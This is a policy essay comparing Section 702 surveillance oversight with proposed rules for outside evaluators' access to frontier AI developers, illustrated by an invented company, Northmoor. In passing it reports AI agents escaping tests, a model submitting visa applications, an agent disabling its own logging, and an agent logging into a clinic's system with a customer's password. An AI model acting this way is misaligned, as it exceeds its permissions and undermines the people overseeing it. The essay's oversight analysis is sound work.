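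A company that thinks a directive is unlawful can ask the FISA Court to change it or set it aside. Within 24 hours, the court assigns a judge, who has five days to throw out frivolous objections and otherwise 30 days to decide. The directive stays in force unless the judge explicitly changes it or sets it aside. If the company refuses to comply, the Attorney General can ask the court to order compliance, and disobeying that order is contempt of court. The company therefore gets a ruling before it faces a penalty, although the judge may rely on secret government filings that the company can't read. Both sides can appeal, unlike in the yearly review of certifications.

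### Yahoo's refusal

In the best-documented challenge, Yahoo refused in late 2007 to obey directives under the Protect America Act, Section 702's predecessor, arguing that warrantless surveillance violated its customers' Fourth Amendment rights. The FISA Court ordered it to comply in April 2008 and would not suspend the order while Yahoo appealed.

The government asked for a fine of at least $250,000 a day. Yahoo's lawyer, Marc Zwillinger, later recounted that the proposed fine would have doubled every week. After n full weeks, the total would have been

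$1.75 million × (2^n − 1),

or about $26 million after four weeks and $446 million after eight. Yahoo began complying in May.

In August 2008 the Court of Review ruled against Yahoo in *In re Directives*. The court let the company argue on behalf of its customers, who couldn't bring a case themselves because the surveillance was secret. But it held that this kind of foreign intelligence collection needs no warrant, and that the safeguards made it reasonable. It also said Yahoo had presented no evidence of actual harm or of a serious risk of error.

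Yahoo could hardly have had such evidence, because it knew which accounts the government had asked for but not what analysts did with the messages. The court published a redacted opinion in January 2009 without naming the company, and the public did not learn that it was Yahoo until 2013.

A company can challenge a directive, but this right is weak because the company knows too little about the surveillance to show what is wrong with it. An AI developer that objected to an evaluator's request would be in a much stronger position, since it would know more about the contested material than anyone else involved.

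### Who counts as a provider

A different company won in 2022, when the FISA Court held that the company was not an "electronic communication service provider", the only kind of company that can receive a directive. The Court of Review agreed in 2023 and left it to Congress to change the definition. The New York Times later reported that the dispute concerned a data centre for cloud computing.

When Congress renewed Section 702 in 2024, it broadened the definition of "electronic communication service provider," the term for those who can receive directives. The old definition covered phone companies, email and storage services, and other communication service providers with access to people's communications. The new one also covers any other service provider with access to equipment that "is being or may be used" to transmit or store communications, but exempts homes, hotels, restaurants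 and community facilities.

Critics objected that nearly every business has a router. Senator Ron Wyden warned that the government could now conscript people who install or repair such equipment. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center for Justice added that a landlord or repair firm cannot pick out one target's emails, so it might have to give the NSA access to equipment that carries everyone's emails.

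The Justice Department answered that it needed the change to close a narrow gap. It promised to use the new wording only for the type of provider in the court case, and to report regularly to Congress on how it did so. Congress didn't name that type in the law because officials treated it as secret, so the public has to rely on the department's promise to keep the use narrow. The promise may have been sincere, but it doesn't bind later administrations, and the wording covers far more than data centres.

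Goyal and colleagues point out that OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face did not trigger mandatory reporting in California, because the state's definition of a "critical safety incident" centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. Illinois copied much of that definition, so a similar breach might not have to be reported there either.

### What AI developers have to open

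No U.S. federal law requires AI developers to give outside evaluators access to their models' internals. The Director of National Intelligence co-signs directives under Section 702 and also chairs the administration's AI task force, but there he has had to rely on voluntary pledges. The main instruments adopted in the United States and the European Union differ mostly in what happens to a company that refuses.

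| Instrument | What it opens, and to whom | If the company refuses | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Internal controls on frontier models, to an outside auditor or evaluator | No legal penalty | Six companies have signed and are due to hire auditors by 31 December |
| Executive order of June 2026 | Frontier models, to the federal government, 30 days before release | No legal penalty | Officials said in August that the framework was ready but did not disclose it |
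| Illinois SB 315 | All materials reasonably necessary for a yearly audit, to an independent auditor | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one | Signed in July; audits begin in 2028 |
| EU Code of Practice | Models with systemic risk, to independent external evaluators, with exceptions | The company must show in another way that it complies with the AI Act | In use, for companies that choose to sign |
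| Article 92 of the EU AI Act | Models, including source code, to the European Commission or experts it appoints | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force, with fines possible since 2 August |

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the "Super Intelligence" safety accord on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the four layers of control it calls for at each company: internal controls, a team that checks them, an independent outsider who assesses whether they work, and a board committee that oversees everyone else. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no regulatory requirements. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as deliberately light-touch, with only a vague reference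 to future laws.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the signatories have since agreed on. By 31 December each company is to hire its auditor, form an internal team to monitor safety, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have held a board committee meeting on compliance. Nothing sets when the auditors must finish or how much they may see, so a company could meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor before that auditor has examined anything.

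The June order lets developers choose whether to give the government early access to their models, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. When the framework was finished, the White House would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The task force was firmer in October. After an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, the task force told companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behaviour by their products, Gold (2026) reported in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. That instruction did not give outsiders access.

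Illinois has the first American law to require outside audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The audit requirement applies to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model with over 10²⁶ computing operations. From January 2028, each company must hire an independent auditor every year. The company and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result.

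The auditor gets "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what the company has published under the law. The company may forbid copying, restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read everything on company premises. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

This duty is real but narrow. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that the auditor checks compliance with the law's framework requirements. The developer writes its own framework, so a company that sets itself a low standard and meets it could pass. The framework does have to cover certain subjects, including the risk that models used inside the company get around its oversight.

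The wording also fits documents better than live systems. The version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state Senate passed doesn't mention interviews with staff or tests on running systems. It does require a detailed assessment of internal controls, so an auditor could argue that staged sessions like those at Northmoor are reasonably necessary. It also penalises a company for not having an audit, but doesn't separately mention withholding a file from the auditor. To penalise that, the state would have to argue that an audit without the file was not the audit the law requires.

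The maximum fine is small for companies of this size. For a developer with yearly revenue of $20 billion,

Illinois, first violation: $1 million / $20 billion = 0.005%

European Union: 3% × $20 billion = $600 million.

The Illinois law may not reach 2028 unchanged. In January 2026 the Justice Department set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). Illinois also lets developers comply by following a federal rule instead, if that rule includes audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's. The accord would hardly qualify, since it requires nothing.

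The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act, and Meta declined to sign it. Signatories must "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" (quoted in Charnock et al.). They may skip this if the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if they have made reasonable efforts to find a qualified evaluator and failed. The second exception is sensible while few evaluators exist, but it gives developers some reason not to search hard.

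Article 92 is closer to a directive. The European Commission can evaluate a model when the documents it has requested are insufficient to judge compliance, or when it is investigating an EU-wide risk. It may appoint independent experts to do the evaluation and demand access through an interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The demand must state its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, and the fine for refusing. The EU's Court of Justice can review any fine.

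However, the Commission makes a separate decision for each evaluation, so Article 92 gives nobody a standing permission. It's also disputed whether the power covers models that a company uses only internally, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think this exemption covers the tests from which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents escaped. The Commission may soon have to settle the question. It planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as December, according to a Bloomberg report that Reuters relayed on 4 December.

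### Proposals for a federal duty

Federal bills have also included audit requirements for frontier developers, as Goyal and colleagues note. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is pending in the House of Representatives and will lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who had called the accord only "a start", outlined a much stronger law in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The essay has no legal force, but under the law it describes, frontier companies would have to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and host evaluators. The government could block dangerous training runs, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

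Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". He was referring to rules that end up serving the companies they are supposed to restrain, often by keeping out competitors. The objection has some force. If hosting evaluators cost $5 million a year, that would be 1% of revenue for a developer earning $500 million but 0.01% for one earning $50 billion. Anthropic already has six METR employees in its offices, so a legal duty would impose on its rivals a cost it has largely accepted.

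But that doesn't make the duty a bad one. A revenue threshold like Illinois's would spare small companies, and evaluators inside Anthropic would also restrain Anthropic. The risk of capture depends more on who writes the access rules and chooses the evaluators. A law that let the largest developers do either would fit Sacks's description.

### What the Constitution allows

The Fourth Amendment also protects businesses from unreasonable searches, so a federal law on evaluators' access would have to be consistent with four Supreme Court decisions about inspections.

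In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), San Francisco had prosecuted a tenant for refusing to let a housing inspector in without a warrant. The Supreme Court held that he could insist on one, but that inspectors don't need to suspect anything about a particular home to get it. A judge can approve inspections across a whole area if they are justified by reasonable standards based on factors such as the age of the buildings or the time since the last inspection. This is probably the nearest thing in ordinary American law to authorisation by category.

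*Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) applied the same reasoning to workplaces. An Idaho plumbing and electrical contractor had turned away a federal safety inspector who had no warrant. The statute allowed inspections without one, but the Court objected that it let inspectors in the field decide almost freely whom to search and when. The agency could still get a warrant by showing that it had picked the business under a general plan based on neutral criteria.

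*New York v. Burger* (1987), which concerned a Brooklyn junkyard that police had searched for stolen car parts, made an exception to the warrant requirement for closely regulated industries. The government can inspect such businesses without a warrant if doing so is necessary to serve a substantial government interest. The law authorizing the inspections must also substitute for a warrant by making them regular and limiting their time, place and scope.

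The Court limited that exception in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest registers to any police officer who asked, and a hotelkeeper who refused could go to jail. The Court struck the rule down because hotelkeepers could not have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they faced a penalty. It added that it had recognised only four closely regulated industries: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards.

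Frontier AI is unlikely to become a fifth closely regulated industry soon, since the United States hardly regulates it. A detailed licensing law might change that, but even then *Burger* would require limits on the inspectors. It would be safer to write the law as though the exception for such industries didn't apply.

*Camara* and *Barlow's* suggest that a yearly, category-level rule could survive a Fourth Amendment challenge. The statute would select developers by neutral criteria, such as revenue and computing power, and an independent body would approve the categories of examination each year. Evaluators wouldn't need to suspect a company of anything. The broad wording from the Northmoor example, "all records and systems relevant to the safe use of AI agents", would be harder to defend because it leaves evaluators nearly as much discretion as the inspector had in *Barlow's*.

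Under *Patel*, a developer must also be able to contest a particular request before it can be punished for refusing. Review must be available but doesn't have to happen for every request, and the developer may have to comply before its appeals are finished, as Yahoo's case showed.

Delay gives a company time to tamper with its records. In *Patel*, the Court accepted that an officer who feared tampering could guard a hotel register while waiting for a ruling. The equivalent for an AI developer is a duty to preserve every log, checkpoint and message from the moment a request arrives. When surprise is necessary, evaluators could ask a judge for a warrant without first notifying the company, a practice the Court has long allowed.

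The Fourth Amendment does not restrict voluntary agreements, because a company can consent to an inspection. It would probably apply to private evaluators acting under a legal mandate, though. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied it to drug tests that private railways carried out under federal rules.

A statute could also copy part of the immunity that comes with a directive. It should protect a developer from lawsuits for showing records to an evaluator, but not from liability for what the records reveal. Otherwise, a developer could escape the consequences of negligence by letting evaluators find it.

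### Northmoor contests a request

In the invented example, Northmoor's duty to comply comes from a contract, since no law requires it to admit the evaluators. Under the contract, as with a directive, a neutral body rules before Northmoor faces any penalty, and the company then has to comply even if it appeals.

In March 2027 the evaluators ask for two months of messages from the internal chat channel where engineers discuss the monitor's alerts. They want to know whether alerts lead staff to act, which is part of the certified category for agent monitoring. Northmoor objects that a chat channel is not a "system" and that the messages contain remarks about colleagues and plans for an unreleased product, both of which the certification excludes. It offers a spreadsheet showing how staff resolved each alert.

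Northmoor has to switch off automatic deletion in the channel until the approver decides. The approver finds that the channel is covered because the certification covers every system used to decide which agent activity Northmoor reviews, and the engineers make that decision in the channel. The spreadsheet would show that somebody closed an alert but not why, and Northmoor's staff would write it after learning what the evaluators were looking for.

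But the approver agrees that the request is too broad. Each discussion of an alert starts with an automatic message that includes a session number, so Northmoor can separate those discussions from everything else. The approver orders Northmoor to hand over the 1,300 discussions that match an alert and lets it keep the rest of the channel private.

Northmoor appeals to the arbitrator named in the contract, a retired judge. The appeal doesn't suspend the order, but the arbitrator can hold back particular items for up to ten working days if releasing them might cause irreversible harm. Northmoor shows this risk for 40 discussions about agents working on the unreleased product and hands over the other 1,260.

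If Northmoor defied the final ruling, the evaluators could ask a court to confirm the ruling as a judgment, and the court could hold Northmoor in contempt if it still didn't comply. A voluntary agreement can therefore gain some of a directive's legal force, but only until the contract ends, and Northmoor could refuse to sign another one for 2028.

The arbitrator rules that Northmoor may black out the product's name, features and launch date, but not an engineer's reason for closing an alert. In one of the 40 discussions, the monitor had flagged an agent for switching off part of its own logging. An engineer had closed the alert without reading it because the team was due to demonstrate the product that afternoon.

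## Limits on keeping and searching what was collected

After an agency collects the Ohio professor's message to the ministry adviser, its minimisation procedures limit how long it may keep the message and with whom it may share it. Its querying procedures set out when staff may search for the message, including by the professor's own name (a US-person query). These rules are nearly the only protection the professor has in the system, since the targeting rules concern the adviser.

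### Keeping, sharing and deleting

*Summary* (Benger, Chertoff and colleagues, 2019) explains that agencies must generally leave an American's identity out of what they share unless readers need it to understand the intelligence. A report might therefore say only that the adviser wrote to "a U.S. person". But agencies may keep and share evidence of a crime for law enforcement. If the professor's message mentioned that she had hidden income from the tax authorities, an agency could share it with a prosecutor who has no interest in the adviser.

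The FBI generally has five years after a certification expires to delete raw messages that nobody has reviewed. It can keep reviewed messages longer, and foreign intelligence indefinitely. Deletion therefore depends on software that identifies whether anyone has reviewed a message. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court described two failures of this software in its opinion of 18 March 2025. In one, an automatic alert marked some messages as empty, and the deletion program could treat any marked message as reviewed.

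The other, much larger failure began with a coding error in a November 2020 update, which stopped the automatic deletion of emails and chats without attachments. The FBI kept about 72 million items too long, some from Section 702 and some from individual FISA orders. Staff opened 130,514 items after their deletion dates and shared information from them 193 times. The FBI had a clear deadline, but evidently no test that would have quickly detected that deletions had stopped.

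### The test for a search

The same opinion sets out a three-part test for almost every search of raw Section 702 data. The person searching must intend to retrieve foreign intelligence, have specific facts that make finding it reasonably likely, and tailor the search to avoid retrieving other material unnecessarily. An FBI agent who learns that a foreign service hopes to recruit the professor could probably search for her email address. Searching for all 900 of her colleagues would probably fail the test unless the agent had facts that pointed to them too.

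Agencies must take extra steps when searching for Americans, and these steps vary by agency. All must record the search term. FBI staff must write down their reasons and get a lawyer or supervisor to approve the search first, unless it could help with a threat to life or serious injury. NSA lawyers approve terms for searching the contents of messages. The CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center require a written statement of facts but no such approval.

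The definition of foreign intelligence is also stricter for Americans. Information about a foreigner only has to *relate* to the country's ability to protect itself, but information about an American has to be *necessary* to it. The court refused the drug certification in February 2025 because the NSA's and CIA's procedures didn't spell out the stricter standard. The judge expected the category to bring in many minor figures in the drug trade, along with Americans' messages that wouldn't meet that standard. The court approved the certification in April after the government revised the procedures. It did not require the same change for the three older categories, where it thought the problem was less likely to arise.

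There is a gap between the rules on targeting and those on searching. An agency may not target the adviser in order to read the professor's messages, but once it has targeted him for a proper reason, it may search for her by name if the search passes the test, even if interest in her is the only reason for the search. Until 2024 the FBI could also search purely for evidence of a crime, so it could use messages collected for foreign intelligence in an ordinary criminal investigation.

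### The FBI's searches from 2018 to 2023

In October 2018, Judge James Boasberg of the FISA Court found two faults in the FBI's procedures. One was that the FBI's records of search terms didn't distinguish Americans from anyone else, although Congress had required a record of every US-person search term. The government argued that finding out who was American would take investigators' time and might discourage useful searches, but Boasberg replied that Congress had already settled that question.

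The other, more serious fault was that FBI staff had run many unjustified searches for Americans, some of which suggested that they misunderstood the standard or were indifferent to it. Boasberg held that the procedures violated FISA and the Fourth Amendment. As a remedy, he endorsed the outside advisers' proposal that, before reading the contents of any messages a search returned, staff write down why they had expected it to find foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime.

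The government appealed. In 2019 the Court of Review agreed with Boasberg about the records, which was enough to send the procedures back. It did not decide whether the missing reasons were also unlawful. The government released both rulings that October, and Benger and colleagues describe them.

The searches that caused the most anger became public in May 2023, when the government released the FISA Court's opinion on the 2021 certifications. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, pointed out how often the court had called the FBI's progress promising and counted seven years of repeated violations.

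The FBI searched for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign and for protesters across the political spectrum, according to the Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026). It also lists searches for members of Congress, a congressional chief of staff, journalists and political commentators, citing other official documents and press reports. An encyclopedia article, *FBI Section 702 query violations*, adds more than 20,000 searches about groups suspected of involvement in the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. Senior FBI officials blamed staff confusion about the standard for searches, which is believable, but Boasberg had identified the same confusion in 2018.

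### Fewer searches, counted differently

The number of searches had already begun to fall by then. The FBI had changed its systems and rules in the summer of 2021, and Congress wrote many of the reforms into law in April 2024. ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) lists the main reforms. Staff must now choose to include Section 702 data in a search, where some systems once included it by default. They need yearly training, written reasons and prior approval to search for an American. They may not search purely for evidence of a crime, except to meet evidence disclosure duties in court cases or to deal with a threat to life. The Justice Department had 180 days to audit each search.

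Comparing the yearly totals requires care because the counting method changed. The earlier figures count every search, while the later ones count each distinct search term once, so six searches using three email addresses count as three. The FBI's reporting year runs from December to November.

| Year to November | FBI searches for Americans | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | About 3.4 million | Searches |
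| 2022 | About 204,000 | Searches |
| 2022 | Nearly 120,000 | Different terms |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Different terms |
| 2024 | 5,518 | Different terms |
| 2025 | 7,413 | Different terms |

The Associated Press' *Report finds big drop in FBI's use of intelligence database* (2025) gives the figures for 2022 to 2024 that count terms, and the last figure comes from an FBI letter that The Record obtained. The fall is very large even allowing for the change in method. The counts don't measure how many people the FBI searched for, since one person may have several email addresses and phone numbers. The NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center together reported 7,724 terms for 2025, slightly more than the FBI, although the NSA counts terms it has approved whether or not anyone uses them.

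The FBI's figure rose by 34% in 2025, and the FBI didn't explain why in its letter. The American Prospect points to searches for evidence that prosecutors have to hand over because it might help a criminal defendant. These searches rose from 17 in 2023 to 113 in 2024 and 1,083 in 2025. If the total includes them and counts them the same way, their growth accounts for about half of the increase. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center suspects that the FBI is misusing this exception. The numbers justify an inquiry, but they would look the same if prosecutors had started to take their duty to hand over such evidence more seriously.

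Recorded searches also now fail the test less often. The failure rate was about 1.8% in the reviews that the court summarised in April 2023, rose to 4.2% in the next set, and had fallen to 0.9% (171 of 19,364) by March 2025. One field office still got 46 of 396 wrong. In the separate audits that the 2024 law required, the Justice Department had by March 2025 reported 31 failures among 4,732 searches for Americans.

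The fall in volume probably did more for privacy than the fall in the error rate. If 1.8% of the 204,000 searches in 2022 had been improper, there would have been about

0.018 × 204,000 ≈ 3,700

improper searches that year. This is a rough figure, because the reviewers did not take a random sample of all searches.

Advance approval seems to have helped, as the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board staff also concluded. In October 2025 the Justice Department's inspector general found that the widespread improper searching of a few years earlier appeared to have stopped, according to Roll Call's *Watchdog finds fewer noncompliant FBI searches under Section 702* (2025). The inspector general had studied only one year and wouldn't say the problem was "entirely in the past" (CQ-Roll Call, 2025). The FBI had considered letting supervisors who aren't lawyers approve some searches, but told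 the inspector general it would not do so for now.

### Searches that nobody counted

These improvements cover only the searches that the FBI recorded as searches. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's March 2025 opinion describes an FBI tool that produced no such record. An agent could open a case file or a target's account and see a list of everyone who had communicated with the target, sometimes with the number of times each person appeared. The agent could then select a person and read their messages.

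With the adviser's account open, an agent could select the professor as a participant without typing her name. The Justice Department eventually told the court, in February 2025, that selecting a participant was a search with that person's account as the search term, although the FBI could argue that the agent was only sorting messages already on the screen. The department is surely right, because the agent ends up reading the same messages whether the agent types her name or selects her.

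The FBI switched the tool off at the department's direction. But the department had no historical data to check whether the searches had been proper, and was still trying to find out what records existed. The Brennan Center concludes that the reported total for 2024 is incomplete and the reported compliance rate unreliable. It also calls the tool an evasion of the 2024 law, though the court didn't find that anyone had meant to avoid the rules.

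The court's secret opinion of March 2026, issued almost exactly a year after this one, also concerns filtering tools. The public knows of it only through press reports and talking points that the administration sent to Congress. The Brennan Center, relying on those press reports, says the FBI had been using another, similar tool and the NSA and CIA had comparable ones. The American Prospect reports that the court ordered the agencies to redesign the tools to comply with the rules on searches for Americans. If these accounts are accurate, the 2025 totals for all three agencies are incomplete too.

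Goitein wants Congress to define a search as anything done to find or read an American's information, wherever it is and however the agency retrieves it. New software features would then not create new exceptions. The definition would need some limit, because an analyst who scrolls through the adviser's inbox will also find the professor's message. A workable limit would be to count something as a search only when someone uses an American's identity to choose what to read.

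### Whether a search needs a warrant

In September 2011, agents arrested a permanent US resident named Hasbajrami as he tried to board a flight to Turkey on his way to Pakistan. He pleaded guilty to attempting to support terrorists and was sentenced to 15 years in prison. The government revealed only afterward that some of its evidence was derived from Section 702. The trial judge let Hasbajrami withdraw his plea but refused to exclude the evidence, so Hasbajrami pleaded guilty again and appealed. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026) describes what happened next in the case.

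In 2019 the federal appeals court in New York held that the government did not need a warrant to collect a defendant's messages with foreign targets. But the judges called searching the stored messages for information about him "a separate Fourth Amendment event" that must be reasonable in itself. They compared the stored messages to a phone that police lawfully seize during an arrest but still need a warrant to search. The judges knew too little about the searches to decide whether the government had conducted them lawfully, so they sent the case back.

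In February 2025 the trial court became the first to hold that such searches presumptively require a warrant. It accepted an exception for foreign intelligence, but only if the purpose goes beyond ordinary law enforcement and getting a warrant would hinder the government. The searches for Hasbajrami met the first condition but not the second, because they took place over many months, which left plenty of time to ask a judge. The court still admitted the evidence because the agents had followed court-approved procedures in good faith. A second appeal was pending in March 2026.

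The FISA Court disagrees, judging the programme as a whole rather than requiring a separate Fourth Amendment justification for each search. EFF objects that the court's first discussion of the 2019 appeal ruling took little more than a page, even though the court had a far fuller record of searches than the judges in New York. If the appeals court upholds the warrant requirement, the FISA Court could continue to approve warrantless searches while trial courts in that region exclude the resulting evidence.

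The best argument for a warrant is that agents run these searches when they already have a particular American in mind. To read that person's messages directly, they would have to show a judge probable cause. It's hard to see why they should need less because another agency already has a copy. The FBI's internal rules also failed for years, and even the improved rules depend on software recording what people do, as the filtering tools show.

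The best argument against requiring a warrant to search information already collected is that it would forbid many early searches, not just slow them down. The Congressional Research Service quotes ODNI's point that a search is often the first step in assessing a threat, before agents could have probable cause. Some searches look for victims, such as companies that foreign hackers have attacked, and agents may never have probable cause to suspect a victim of anything. Others clear people, for instance by showing that a traveller merely shares a terrorist's name.

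Letting victims consent to a search can meet part of this objection. Three bills before Congress in 2026 would require a warrant to access Americans' information. If Congress applied the requirement only to reading the contents of messages, an agent could still learn that the professor had been in touch with a target, but would need a judge's approval to read what she wrote. The early-stage problem would remain, but the law already accepts the same loss when agents want to tap an American's phone.

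The workload of requiring warrants also looks more manageable now. The FBI's 7,413 terms come to about 20 a day, compared with more than 9,000 searches a day in 2021. That is still nearly 27 times the number of probable-cause orders the FISA Court issued in 2025, though many searches would find nothing that needed a warrant. For suspects, the case for requiring a warrant before reading the results seems stronger than the case against, provided there is a real exception for emergencies.

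### What evaluators come across by accident

Evaluators working inside an AI company would also see things they weren't looking for, such as customers' conversations in agents' logs and remarks about colleagues in staff chat. Charnock and colleagues warn that staff may tell evaluators informally about concerns they haven't raised with management, and that the settings of sandboxes and access controls are themselves security risks.

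The main danger differs with the material, so the rules should too. The rules below are a proposed design.

| Material | Main danger | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' conversations | Evaluators learn private facts about people who never agreed to an assessment | Remove identifying details at once, and never search by customer |
| Staff messages | Managers discover who criticised them | Store names separately, and bar the developer from using the evaluators' copies for discipline |
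| Trade secrets | A competitor learns a training method | Keep the details on the developer's servers, and publish the risk without the method |
| Security details | An attacker uses a password or an unrepaired flaw | Tell the developer's security team the same day, and publish only after a repair |

The rules should let evaluators use a record only for the question they obtained it to answer, unless they first write down a reason for another use that fits a certified category. The rules should also treat any step that uses a person's identity to select records as a search, whether the evaluator types a name, picks it from a list or gives it to an AI agent. This matters more for evaluators than it did for the FBI, because one instruction to an agent ("find everyone who complained about the deadline") could replace thousands of searches.

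Charnock and colleagues suggest company laptops, restricted accounts and activity logs, and other fields already use similar controls. The European Central Bank's inspectors get a lockable office and read-only access to a bank's systems. In American patent cases, one side's experts read the other's source code on secured computers from which they can't take copies. Logs can reveal when an evaluator goes beyond the agreed subject or misuses access that was otherwise proper.

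But the developer can also see from those logs what the evaluators are reading and whom they have spoken to. An outside custodian, such as the body that approved the certification, should therefore keep the full logs. If something suggests a leak, the developer would receive an alert with enough detail to stop it.

A rule on later use has to bind both the evaluators and the developer. Evaluators shouldn't use what they learn in work for a competitor, or search customers' conversations for evidence of crimes. If they come across someone planning violence, they should report this to the developer's abuse team, which presumably has a procedure for such cases. The developer shouldn't use the evaluators' records to identify an employee who spoke to them. The agreement should also preserve evaluators' whistleblowing rights, as Charnock and colleagues suggest, because confidentiality could otherwise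 prevent them from lawfully reporting a serious danger.

### Who controls the notes

Notes are harder to regulate than files because they contain the evaluators' thinking. Charnock and colleagues mention that lawyers can review the notes, or a third party can hold them in escrow, to keep secrets from getting out. They warn that too much developer control over access, notes or records could undermine an assessment's independence, or at least its credibility.

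Letting a developer read the evaluators' notes could damage an evaluation even if nobody deleted anything. A developer that reads the notes each evening knows what the evaluators will test next. It could repair that system overnight, which is good for safety, but the report would then describe conditions that hadn't existed the day before. Engineers would also speak less freely if their employer's lawyers would read what they said.

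Deletion can also remove the evidence for a finding. In the invented example, evaluators learned that a Northmoor engineer had closed an alert unread because the team was about to demonstrate a product. Northmoor's lawyers might delete that sentence from the notes because it reveals a commercial plan. If the company later disputed the finding, the evaluators would have only their memory to support it.

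Escrow avoids most of this. The evaluators would write their notes freely on company computers and send a sealed copy to the custodian every day. Before they took notes off the premises, a lawyer who doesn't report to the team under assessment could remove only passwords, customers' identities and technical secrets. If the evaluators complained, the custodian could compare the edited notes with the sealed copy.

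Keeping the notes is risky because a court might demand them. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators should notify the developer of any such demand, where the law allows, and ask the court to protect sensitive parts. Deleting everything after publication would reduce that risk but make errors impossible to correct. A reasonable compromise is to keep the notes for a fixed dispute period, then delete whatever identifies people.

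### One transcript at Northmoor

On 12 April 2027, an evaluator at the invented developer Northmoor is reading agents' work sessions that the monitor didn't flag. In one, an agent was fixing a fault reported by a customer who manages a dental clinic. To reproduce the fault, it had copied her entire conversation with Northmoor's chatbot into its log. She had asked the chatbot to tidy a list of patients and had accidentally pasted in the password to the clinic's booking system, which the agent then used to log in.

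The certification covers agents' sessions but excludes customers' accounts. The evaluator may therefore read as much of the conversation as she needs to understand what the agent did. She marks the conversation as customer material and records that she opened the session to look for harmful acts the monitor missed.

Software then makes a working copy that replaces the names, the patients' details and the password with labels. It moves the evaluators' copy of the original to a sealed store, which opens only if the lead evaluator and the approver both agree. Northmoor's security team hears about the password immediately, because waiting could harm the clinic, and tells the manager to change it. The incident also triggers an early review of the certification, because an agent has entered an outside system without permission.

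The next day, a colleague proposes pulling every session that mentions the clinic to see whether it has happened before. The second evaluator refuses, because that would be a search for a customer, and suggests looking instead for sessions in which any agent used a password from a customer's text. This search finds three more cases, all involving other customers, which a search for the clinic would have missed.

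In May, Northmoor's training team asks for the working copy so that it can teach the next model not to do this. The purpose is good, but the team would be using the customer's words for something unrelated to the assessment, and removing names doesn't always hide who someone is. The approver has the evaluators write a fictional conversation with the same structure instead. Northmoor still has the original in its own customer records, which are covered by its privacy terms rather than the evaluators' rules.

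The evaluators report on 30 June that agents used customers' passwords in four sessions and that the monitor missed all four. Northmoor has 30 days to dispute this, and argues that the clinic's manager had invited the agent to log in. The lead evaluator and the approver open the sealed original and find that she had asked only for help with the list. If the evaluators had deleted the original in April, they couldn't have settled the point.

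The sealed copy reaches its deletion date on 30 July. In early April, the approver had placed a made-up conversation with the same deadline in the same session log as a test. After the deletion program runs, the approver searches all the evaluators' systems for a phrase from the made-up conversation and finds it in an index that their AI agent had built before anyone marked the customer's transcript. The index also contains the clinic's conversation. The evaluators delete both conversations on 6 August and change the agent's software so that every copy of a record has the same deletion date as the original.

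## Audits and error reports

The approver at Northmoor found the leftover copies of the clinic's conversation by planting a fake record and searching for it. Section 702's overseers rely mostly on records the agencies keep about themselves and on reports of compliance incidents, which are violations of the approved procedures.

### Who checks Section 702 afterwards

| Overseer | What it sees | How often | What it can order | Latest known state |
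|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agencies' compliance staff (here, the FBI's auditors) | Logs of searches and the written reasons for them | Weekly for searches for Americans, samples of the rest | They flag errors, and the FBI can suspend a person's access | The separate audit office closed in 2025, and its seven auditors moved |
| Justice Department and ODNI | Targeting decisions and FBI search logs | About every two months for targeting, weekly for searches for Americans | The department can tell an agency to stop a practice, and reports breaches to the FISA Court | At work in spring 2026, though the legal duty to audit every search was due to end by 20 April |
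| Inspectors general | Files and staff of their own agency | When they choose, or when Congress asks | Nothing; they recommend | The Justice Department's published a review in October 2025 |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Classified files and briefings | Reports in 2014, 2023 and 2026 | Nothing; it advises | One member and no quorum in April 2026 |
| Congressional committees | Twice-yearly reports, court opinions, closed briefings | Throughout the year | Subpoenas, and changes to the law | At work, with limits on watching the FISA Court |

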